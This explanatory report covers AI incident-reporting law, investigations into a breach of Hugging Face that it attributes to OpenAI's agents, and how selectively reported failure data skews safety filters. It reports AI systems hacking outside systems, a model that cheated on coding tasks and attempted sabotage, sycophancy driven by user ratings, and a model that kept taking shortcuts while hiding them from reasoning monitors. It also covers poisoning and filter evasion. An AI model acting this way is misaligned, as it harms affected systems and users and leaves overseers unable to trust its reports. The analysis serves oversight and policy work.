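California had earlier considered a wider definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the wording. The definition didn't require anyone to have been hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told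 Mission Local that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake.

In Congress, an early version of the proposed FRONTIER Act took a similar approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of that version's four kinds of incident, including losing control of a model, required no harm. Congress hadn't passed the bill by early December 2026.

A wide definition also has a drawback. If developers had been required to report, within days, each of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September, officials could have missed the few that mattered. Developers could instead report the gravest cases promptly and give regular totals for the rest, which would lose less information than ignoring the rest. NHTSA already combines five-day and monthly reports in this way.

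*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and that how to sort this information is one of the state's main choices. Some contributors have since joined organizations that are part of the system the report describes. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

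### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying its own conclusion, because a court can ask what the facts already suggested.

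New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to take reports from developers and the public. Repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) reports that New York's regulators can write rules to fill in the law's details, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions.

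A shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI disclosed it publicly within about a day of realising that its models were responsible. Whether the breach counted as a reportable incident did matter, and New York's rules on that are now close to California's. The RAISE text that the New York State Senate published in 2025 had almost the same broad list of incidents as SB 1047. Lawmakers then amended it, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically.

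### The European Union and unreleased models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's. METR (2026) sets out the deadlines in the code of practice that accompanies the Act:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
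| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must explain the root cause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta hasn't, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

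A break-in at another company fits the EU's list much better than California's, because the EU's doesn't require deaths or a billion-dollar loss. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI said it never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack, so on a plain reading the reporting duty didn't apply.

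One can argue for a wider reading because parts of the code clearly apply before release, such as its recommendation that evaluators get at least 20 working days with a model. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has some duties while still testing it, and these could reasonably cover an incident during those tests. The argument is much weaker for a purely experimental model. If the exclusion covers such models completely, developers have no duty to report incidents involving some of their least tested systems, and a change of release plans could affect whether an incident must be reported.

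OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the German wiki, which shows that a developer may report an incident from a test whether or not it has to. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Investigations after the breach

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena covers incidents arising from the operations of OpenAI and its models, so it isn't limited to those that meet SB 53's definition.

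On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations, lacking proper safeguards and endangering public and private computer systems. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. By early December no court had ruled on the allegations. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident, which may help the state where its reporting law fell short.

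The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports at the start of October that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to widen. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

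An investigator with a subpoena decides which records are relevant, but has to know that something happened before asking about it. In July, investigators knew because Hugging Face and OpenAI had gone public. Under the reporting laws, the developer usually decides first whether an event meets the definition, and an event that it judges not to meet it never reaches the official record. A car company needs little judgment to tell whether an air bag went off, but an AI developer has to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If it decides not, no official may ever review that decision. California's first annual summary could therefore record no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that year.

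## What does a model learn from failure data with some failures left out?

AI developers use failure data to train their models as well as test them. If developers rarely receive data on a kind of failure, their models get little training in avoiding it, and their tests seldom check for it.

### From complaint to training data

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a prescribed heart drug, and the user complains. The developer can have someone write a better answer and train the model to imitate it. It can also use the bad answer to help train a safety filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or answers. The filter learns from many examples labelled harmful or harmless. Finally, the developer can keep the user's question as a test for future models.

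Developers can use red-team findings in the same ways. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes an automated version, in which one AI model writes harmful requests and another writes a safe response to each. Developers can then train on the pairs. The researchers varied the wording of the requests, their harmful purpose and the tactics for getting past safeguards. Each kind of variety made the trained models substantially safer.

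User feedback can enter training more directly. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Users' ratings can be part of the score, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

A supplier with a stake in the outcome can affect all of this material. A business that runs a chatbot on someone else's model decides which complaints to forward to the developer. A red-teaming contractor paid for each successful attack has a reason to repeat whatever works fastest. A developer that publishes its red-team findings can leave out the failures it hasn't fixed, and a vendor that sells both data and evaluations can leave the same failures out of both.

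These gaps can spread because researchers reuse each other's datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-team datasets. Twelve had built their own, while the other ten had reused existing ones and so inherited the original creators' decisions about what counts as harm. One widely used dataset follows Anthropic's own framework for helpful and harmless answers. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only 3 agreed to an interview, so the study offers little evidence about what companies do in private.

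### A filter that scores 90% and catches 69%

If a server crash wipes out a random tenth of a company's complaints, the rest are still representative. Statisticians call the lost complaints "missing completely at random." Data is "missing not at random" when the chance that a record is missing depends on what it would have shown. In failure data, this happens when some kinds of failure are more likely to be reported than others.

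Suppose a company runs a health chatbot on a developer's model, and the chatbot fails 1,000 times in one year. The company sends the developer most of the offensive answers, which are only embarrassing, but very little of the dangerous advice, which could lead to lawsuits.

| Kind of failure | Happened | Passed on | Share passed on | Share the filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive answers | 600 | 480 | 80% | 95% |
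| B: dangerous advice | 400 | 40 | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 52% | |

Dangerous advice makes up 40% of the failures but only about 8% of the reports. The developer trains a filter on the reports, which contain twelve times as many offensive answers as pieces of dangerous advice. The filter becomes good at catching offensive answers and poor at catching dangerous advice. The developer then tests it on further reports from the same company, which have the same mix:

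score on the company's reports = (480 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.30) / 520 = 90%

share of all failures caught = (600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 69%.

The filter misses 310 of every 1,000 failures, and 280 of those are dangerous advice. The developer can't see this because the test data has the same gap as the training data. Ten times as many reports would narrow the margin of error, but the filter would still score 90% while catching only 69% of failures.

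The problem comes more from which failures are missing than from how many. If the company had passed on 52% of each kind, the developer would still have had 520 reports, but the same filter would have scored 69% on them.

The test can also lead the developer to choose the wrong filter. Suppose another filter catches 85% of offensive answers and 80% of dangerous advice. It scores about 85% on the company's reports, so the developer chooses the one that scores 90%. In real use, the rejected filter would have caught 83% of failures, compared with 69% for the chosen one.

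Separate scores for each kind of failure would reveal the weakness if the developer had enough examples. But if the developer sets aside a fifth of the 520 reports for testing, it will have about 96 offensive answers and 8 pieces of dangerous advice. A filter that catches 2 of those 8 could plausibly have a true catch rate of 10% or 50% for dangerous advice. If the company had shared no examples of dangerous advice, the developer might not have thought to test for it.

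*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recommends testing models regularly on newly discovered problems. This is sensible, but it won't reveal the missing failures if the same company supplies the new problems. The developer needs some failure reports from people with different reasons for reporting.

### Gaps in real datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much better filters score when the test shares its sources with their training data. Fomin trained filters to recognise malicious requests, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, and scored each filter by how often it rated a random malicious request as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

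One typical filter got 99.7% of these comparisons right when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. When Fomin kept a whole dataset out of training and tested the filter on it, accuracy fell to 91.2%, which raised the errors from about 3 per 1,000 comparisons to 88.

Part of the explanation is that filters could learn to recognise the datasets. Six contained only malicious requests and five only harmless ones, so a filter could do well by treating anything that looked like an office email as harmless. The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data ranged from about 1 to 25 percentage points, depending on the dataset, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for it. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and may benefit from doubts about existing filters, but published the code so that others can check the result.

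Young (2025) tested ten public filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best one's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

Language is another source of gaps. Developers use incidents from the field to improve their models, but incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that harms to people who speak other languages are therefore less likely to influence the next round of training. Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, 75 harmful requests in English and in each of five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 requests in other languages (9.3%).

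This small experiment used 75 requests, each in five languages, for a total of 375. A program translated the requests, and an AI model judged the answers. The result suggests that English tests miss some failures, but it can't show that missing incident reports caused those failures.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, are a clearer example of the same problem. Their makers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study that Gaikwad cites found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Testing them on more light-skinned people would not have revealed this difference.

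Datasets can also leave out whole ways of using a model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 of whom worked on single requests rather than longer conversations. But an automated test that Gaikwad cites found up to nearly three times as many failures in longer non-English conversations as in single English requests.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then attempted sabotage in programming work. Safety training on chat-style requests made it behave well in chat-style tests, but those tests couldn't show whether it would still attempt sabotage while programming.

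Most of these gaps probably come from habit, convenience and the backgrounds of the people who build datasets, but a supplier with something to hide would add more.

### Users who liked the wrong answers

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, three days after it had finished releasing the update. Users' approval had helped make the updated model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

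OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the scores it used in training. It later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and that, together with other changes, they had weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The users had no commercial stake in the model, but most people enjoy hearing that they are right. Someone who gets a wrong train time will probably notice and may press thumbs-down, but if the model encourages them to quit a job on impulse, they may press thumbs-up and regret the decision months later. Ratings are therefore likely to record factual mistakes more reliably than harmful flattery. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

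OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their job was to judge how the model behaved, while users mostly showed whether they liked it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

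It isn't clear how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

### Penalising the report

A developer can also lose failure data by penalising the people or systems that report failures. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, the model's scores also depended on its written reasoning, so mentioning a shortcut could lower the score. Wording related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

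Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run, so someone who counted only mentions of cheating would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

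This result can occur without any intention to hide the shortcuts, because training made the penalised sentences rarer and the model could take shortcuts without writing those sentences. People can respond to penalties similarly, as the workers did when their employer rewarded low injury counts. A business that pays higher fees whenever it reports a chatbot failure would also have a reason to report fewer failures.

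### Omission and poisoning

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change how a model behaves. An attacker might label dangerous requests as harmless so that a filter learns to let them through. Developers can look for poisoned examples by checking the labels and tracing where each example came from, then remove them.

These checks would find nothing wrong with the health chatbot company's data, because all 520 reports are genuine and correctly labelled. To repair the data, the developer would have to find the 480 missing failures, 360 of which are dangerous advice. The company may not care how the filter turns out, since its aim was to avoid lawsuits. A supplier that does care could steer the model by choosing which true reports to send, and checks on individual examples wouldn't catch that either.

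## Can training be protected from suppliers who want a particular model?

Some suppliers care how the finished model behaves and can work out in advance what a developer will do with their data. The fashion chain Zara, for example, predicted each shop's demand with regression, which fits a formula to data, and the data included store managers' requests for stock. The managers' pay depended largely on their shops' sales, so they often asked for more stock than they needed, especially when they expected a popular item to run short. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) used this case in *Incentive compatible regression learning* to ask whether a learning method can be strategyproof, meaning that a supplier gains nothing by exaggerating.

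### The mean and the median

Suppose a developer asks five suppliers how many of every 100 medical answers from a chatbot should carry a warning. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and each wants the final figure to be as close as possible to its own. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 4.6. But if the supplier that wants 9 reports 30, the mean rises to 8.8, close to what that supplier wanted.

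The median, or middle report, is 4, and it stays at 4 whether the supplier that wants 9 reports 9 or 30. That supplier can change the median only by reporting less than 4, which would lower it. Similarly, the suppliers that want 2 and 3 could only raise the median, moving it further from what they want. Groups can't gain either. To raise the median above 4, the suppliers that want 5 and 9 would need help from one that wants 4 or less, and that supplier would end up worse off.

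This argument requires every supplier to prefer figures closer to its own, which economists call single-peaked preferences. A rival that wants the chatbot to be bad doesn't fit this description, but the median limits the damage it can do. If the other four reports are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a fifth report from 0 to 100 can only put the median somewhere from 3 to 4, but it could put the mean anywhere from 2.8 to 22.8.

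The same idea works for regression. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the reports, and the median is the one with the smallest total absolute distance. Dekel and colleagues proved that if each supplier provides one data point, choosing the formula with the smallest total absolute error is strategyproof, even against groups of suppliers. Their proof also requires that any blend of two permitted formulas is permitted, and that the developer fixes a rule for breaking ties. Minimising squared error, which is very common, isn't strategyproof.

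Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, found a wider family of strategyproof methods that work with any number of input variables. They also showed that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method has at least twice the squared error of ordinary regression.

People can easily be wrong about whether a method is strategyproof. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier proof that a method built entirely from medians was strategyproof. In one of their counterexamples, a supplier wants the fitted line to pass through 3 at its own data point. The line passes through 1 there if the supplier truthfully reports 3, but rises to 1.8 if the supplier reports 1.8.

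### Suppliers with several data points

Even the median stops being strategyproof when a supplier provides more than one value. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one supplier holds the values 1, 1 and 0, and another holds 0, 0 and 1. The developer takes the median of all six values and picks the lower number in a tie. Honest reports produce a tie, so the result is 0. If the first supplier reports its 0 as a 1, the median becomes 1, which matches two of that supplier's three true values instead of one.

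The developer can prevent this by replacing each of a supplier's values with that supplier's median before taking the overall median. The first supplier's values then become 1, 1 and 1 whether it lies or not. But the total error can be up to three times the minimum, and Dekel and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method without payments can guarantee better. This method also fails for formulas as simple as a straight line with an adjustable slope and starting height. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the result offers it little direct protection.

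Payments can help. Dekel and colleagues describe a scheme that charges each supplier according to how badly the final formula fits everyone else's data. Each supplier acting alone then does best by being honest, though groups can still gain by colluding. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) proposes paying suppliers according to how much their data improves a model's accuracy on a test set. It assumes that suppliers care about the payment and the effort of collecting data, but not about how the model turns out. A company would probably give up the payment if it expected a model trained on honest data to cost it millions in lawsuits.

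### Preference labels

Preference labels are choices between answers, not numerical scores, so the developer has to use many of them to estimate what each labeller values. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labellers choose their labels to steer the model.

One of their examples has two labellers and two possible answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first labeller values only directness and the second only caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on caution. A developer that adds up the labellers' benefits will train the model to give A, because its total benefit is 1 (0.5 for each labeller) and B's is 0.75.

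The first labeller can do better by labelling as though it disliked caution. Answer A then appears worth nothing to this labeller, since its directness and caution cancel out. The developer sees a total of 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so it chooses B. The first labeller's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a much worse case, in which a single strategic labeller reduces the total benefit almost to zero, however many labellers there are. The labeller pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, such as a particular layout, because the only answer with that feature also gives the labeller a tiny real benefit. This worst case depends on letting one person claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A developer could cap the strength of each labeller's estimated preferences, but that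 would not prevent the lie in the directness example, which needs no great exaggeration.

Making the method fully strategyproof can harm the results just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, meaning the best way for the model to behave. With ten labellers, it may achieve only a tenth of the possible benefit, even with more labels.

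In their proof, each possible answer is a candidate in an election and each labeller is a voter. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that a voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the others, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The dictatorship produces a total value of about 1 when almost 10 was possible. A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers avoids dictatorship, but both answers may be nearly worthless. Choosing a rule at random doesn't avoid the problem either.

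This theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order, so it doesn't apply to the median here. A supplier that wants 9 warnings will always prefer 5 to 4 and 4 to 3, and this regularity makes it possible to have a rule under which suppliers can't gain by misreporting what they want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which a median would also work for preference labels. Their method has four steps:

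1. Estimate from each labeller's choices how much that person values each feature of an answer.
2. Work out a margin of error for each estimate.
3. Take the median across labellers, one feature at a time.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

This method is approximately strategyproof. A labeller may gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can change a median, but the limit on that gain roughly halves when each person provides four times as many labels. The policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and labels grow, provided the labels per person grow faster than the square of the number of labellers.

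These guarantees assume that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that each labeller's comparisons cover the full range of ways the model might behave. The most demanding assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The developer then only has to decide whether to turn each feature up or down, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each one. Labellers gain nothing by voting against their own wishes when there are only two options. The directness example violates this assumption because the model can become more direct only by becoming less cautious. Real answers involve many such trade-offs, for example between brevity and completeness.

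It is less clear how easily labellers can manipulate companies' ordinary training, which pools everyone's labels without tracking who gave them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that pooling can work like a Borda count, a voting system in which each voter's ranking gives a candidate points for every rival placed below it. A labeller can then help a favourite answer by ranking its strongest competitor below answers the labeller likes less. Red-teamers and ordinary users may have reasons to do the same.

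In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result. They found that pooled training approaches a strategyproof method if labellers always pick the answer they prefer, without random errors, and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. But they treat a model in use as choosing between two answers at a time, so a labeller who ranks a good answer below a worse one will get the worse one whenever that pair comes up. If a model picks the highest-scoring of many possible answers, the labeller may never get the worse one, so the warning about Borda counts still seems relevant.

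Wojtowicz and colleagues also examined a method that answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would. The method is strategyproof. Its loss of total benefit has no limit in the worst case, but was moderate in four sets of real preferences, including one from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers.

### Reports that nobody can check

A developer with only one supplier can't take the median of several reports. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory of cheap talk to this situation. One side holds a private dataset and can send any report about it at no cost, and the other side can't check the report before choosing a model.

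In the simplest version, a model is a number from 0 to 1, such as how readily a filter lets requests through. The true data determines w, the best number for the developer, but the supplier prefers w + b. Both sides know b. Before receiving the supplier's report, the developer considers every value of w equally likely.

As with other cheap talk, the developer can't trust a precise report, but a rough one can be credible. Suppose the supplier says only whether w is below or above some cutoff t. The developer then picks the middle of the range, which is t/2 after "below" and (1 + t)/2 after "above". For the supplier to be honest on both sides of the cutoff, a supplier whose w is exactly t must like the two outcomes equally. Its ideal, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

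t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The supplier can credibly report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the developer picks 0.15 or 0.65 in response. The cutoff reaches 0 when b is 0.25, and at that value or higher, no report is informative. Smaller values of b allow finer categories, as the table shows. Its last column gives the developer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

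| Gap (b) | Most categories the supplier can credibly use | Cutoffs | Models the developer picks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, closer together near 0 | Seven | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.29 |

If the developer let the supplier choose the model outright, the supplier would pick w + b, and the error would be exactly b. In each of the first four rows, this error is smaller than the typical error from interpreting the reports carefully. But a developer would have to be very sure that b was small before letting the supplier choose.

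Aryal and colleagues were mainly interested in the reverse situation, in which a user gives honest data to a company that wants to train a biased model, for instance one that recommends the company's own products. The user must decide how much to reveal. The mathematics is the same for a biased supplier, because the result depends only on the gap between the two parties' ideal models.

A developer can learn more from a supplier's reports when a model has many adjustable features, because the two sides may disagree about only some of them. A drug company might want a medical chatbot to play down one drug's side effects but have no stake in how it explains broken bones. Aryal and colleagues show that if the disputed and undisputed features are statistically independent, the supplier can report the undisputed ones exactly and be vague only about the rest. If the developer's prior beliefs are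 also spread equally in every direction around their average, reports can carry some information however much the two sides disagree. For arbitrary prior beliefs, computing the supplier's best report can be impractical.

### When one developer supplies nearly everything

If several companies pool their failure reports to train a shared safety filter, and one large developer supplies 90% of the reports, any method based on the median of all the reports will give that developer whatever it wants. The method is still strategyproof, but only because the developer has no need to lie.

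The usual measures of success wouldn't reveal a problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues judge a policy by its average benefit to the labellers, whom they assume to be representative of the wider population. If one supplier provided all the labels, a model that suited that supplier perfectly would get the best possible score. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that in ordinary training, the makeup of the labeller pool already determines how much weight each view gets.

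The companies could give every supplier equal weight, however many reports it sends. Chen and colleagues allow such weights in regression, as long as the organisers set them without looking at the reported values. With ten suppliers, the large developer's weight would fall from 90% to 10%. The filter would then learn much less from most of the evidence, including failures that only the large developer has seen.

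Equal weights also give suppliers a reason to create duplicate identities. In the warnings example, the supplier that wants 9 can open four more accounts and report 9 from each. The nine reports are then 2, 3, 4, 5 and five 9s, so the median is 9. A large developer wouldn't need fake accounts, since reports from its subsidiaries and contractors could look like those of separate suppliers.

Suppliers can also leave cases out, which is a more basic problem. In the work on medians and preference labels, the developer knows which cases the suppliers are judging, so suppliers can lie only about the answers. Dekel and colleagues note that a supplier with a single value gains nothing by withholding it, because the developer fits the model to everyone else's values. With failure reports, the supplier decides which cases the developer sees. The health chatbot company that reported few cases of dangerous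 advice had labelled every report correctly, so a strategyproof way of combining labels would have made no difference.

The cheap-talk model does allow for omission, because the supplier can send any dataset. But the developer has to know how large the supplier's stake is. Outsiders can often guess the direction of a large developer's interests, but rarely their strength. If those training the filter believe b is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, the supplier will never send the lowest of the three reports in the table, and the other two will lead the trainers to choose models that are too high on average.

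An independent estimate of the right answer can help. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) replaces each supplier's values with that supplier's median, as Dekel and colleagues do, then adds copies of the independent estimate before taking the overall median. When the number of copies is 60% of the number of values supplied, the total error is at most 1.5 times the minimum if the estimate is right, compared with 3 times without it. If the estimate is wrong, the error can reach 9 times the minimum.

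This works for estimating a number, but Balkanski and Zhu found that such advice generally doesn't help with sorting cases into two classes, as a safety filter does when it separates harmful cases from harmless ones. Such advice also doesn't protect against a supplier that sends nearly all the data. At that setting, any supplier with more than 80% of the values outweighs the independent estimate and all the other suppliers combined.

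## Can the missing failures be estimated?

Even a strategyproof method can't use failures that a supplier never reports. Statisticians can estimate how many are missing, but only with information that the supplier doesn't control, such as the number of tests it ran or a second list of failures that someone else compiled.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 safety tests and reports the results of 700, including 14 failures. If the other 300 tests all went well, the failure rate was 1.4%. If they all failed, it was 31.4%. In general,

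reported failures / all tests ≤ true rate ≤ (reported failures + unreported tests) / all tests.

The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the results are missing. It would be just as wide if a developer ran ten times as many tests and withheld the same share.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that the statistician William Cochran tried something similar for surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the ranges were often very wide.

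The 14 failures in 700 reported tests give a rate of 2%, but the rate for all tests is the same only if the unreported tests failed equally often, which is hard to believe when the developer chose what to report. Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. If the unreported tests failed at least as often as the reported ones, the true rate is at least 2%. If they failed at most five times as often, it is at most 4.4%.

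The developer can defeat the method by understating how many tests it ran. If it claims to have run only 720, the range narrows to 1.9%–4.7%, although the true rate could still be 31.4%.

### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many of a second catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture, and it also works with lists of incidents:

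estimated total = first list × second list / incidents on both lists.

If a developer lists 60 incidents, outsiders list 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the outsiders found a third of the developer's incidents. If they also found a third of all incidents, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. The two lists contain 80 different incidents, so an estimated 40 are on neither list.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, estimated the total number of kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital, including unrecorded cases. A pharmacist's review of patient records found 445 cases over six months. The national side-effect database had 36, of which 27 were also in the review. The estimated total was 593, with a 95% confidence interval of 485 to 702, so about 139 cases were in neither source. The national database had only 6.1% of the estimated total,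 even though French health professionals have a legal duty to report side effects.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Conspicuous incidents often violate this assumption because everyone notices them. The 60, 40 and 20 in the first example could have come from these figures:

| Kind of incident | True number | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both lists |
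|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Quiet | 240 | 30 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 280 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The estimate is still 120, but the true total is 280. Estimating each kind of failure separately would give the correct totals, 40 and 240, but the estimate of 240 depends on only two matches, and a third would lower it to 160.

The French figures may be too low for this reason. About 53% of the cases in the national database were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in the hospital review. If the review was also more likely to catch severe cases, the true total was above 593. Rey and colleagues couldn't test this statistically with only two lists. They judged the lists independent because the hospital department behind the review doesn't usually report side effects.

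A developer can exploit the same weakness by admitting only to incidents that outsiders have already published. If outsiders have published 40 incidents and the developer lists 20 of them, the estimated total is 20 × 40 / 20 = 40, and no incidents appear to be missing.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents' activity logs, using a system that also kept a complete count for comparison. The system replayed recorded agent sessions while parts of its logging equipment shut down and restarted. Theodoro combined the incomplete logs with a record of the changes the agents left behind. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those runs count as misses, it is unclear whether the method met its 90% target.

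The method did much worse in simulations where the missing records weren't random. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible change, the method's interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning. Someone who deleted the records of one kind of action to hide it would create this pattern.

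### Gaps in published results

Researchers who combine many studies of one question can look for signs that some are missing. In a funnel plot, each study is a dot, with its result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster near the top and small ones spread out below, so the dots should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results never appeared, one lower corner will be empty.

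A common test for this fits the line

result / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error),

where the standard error measures a study's random error. If a is clearly different from zero, the funnel is lopsided. Another method, trim and fill, adds mirror images of the dots that have no counterpart on the other side. Both assume that small and large studies are measuring the same effect.

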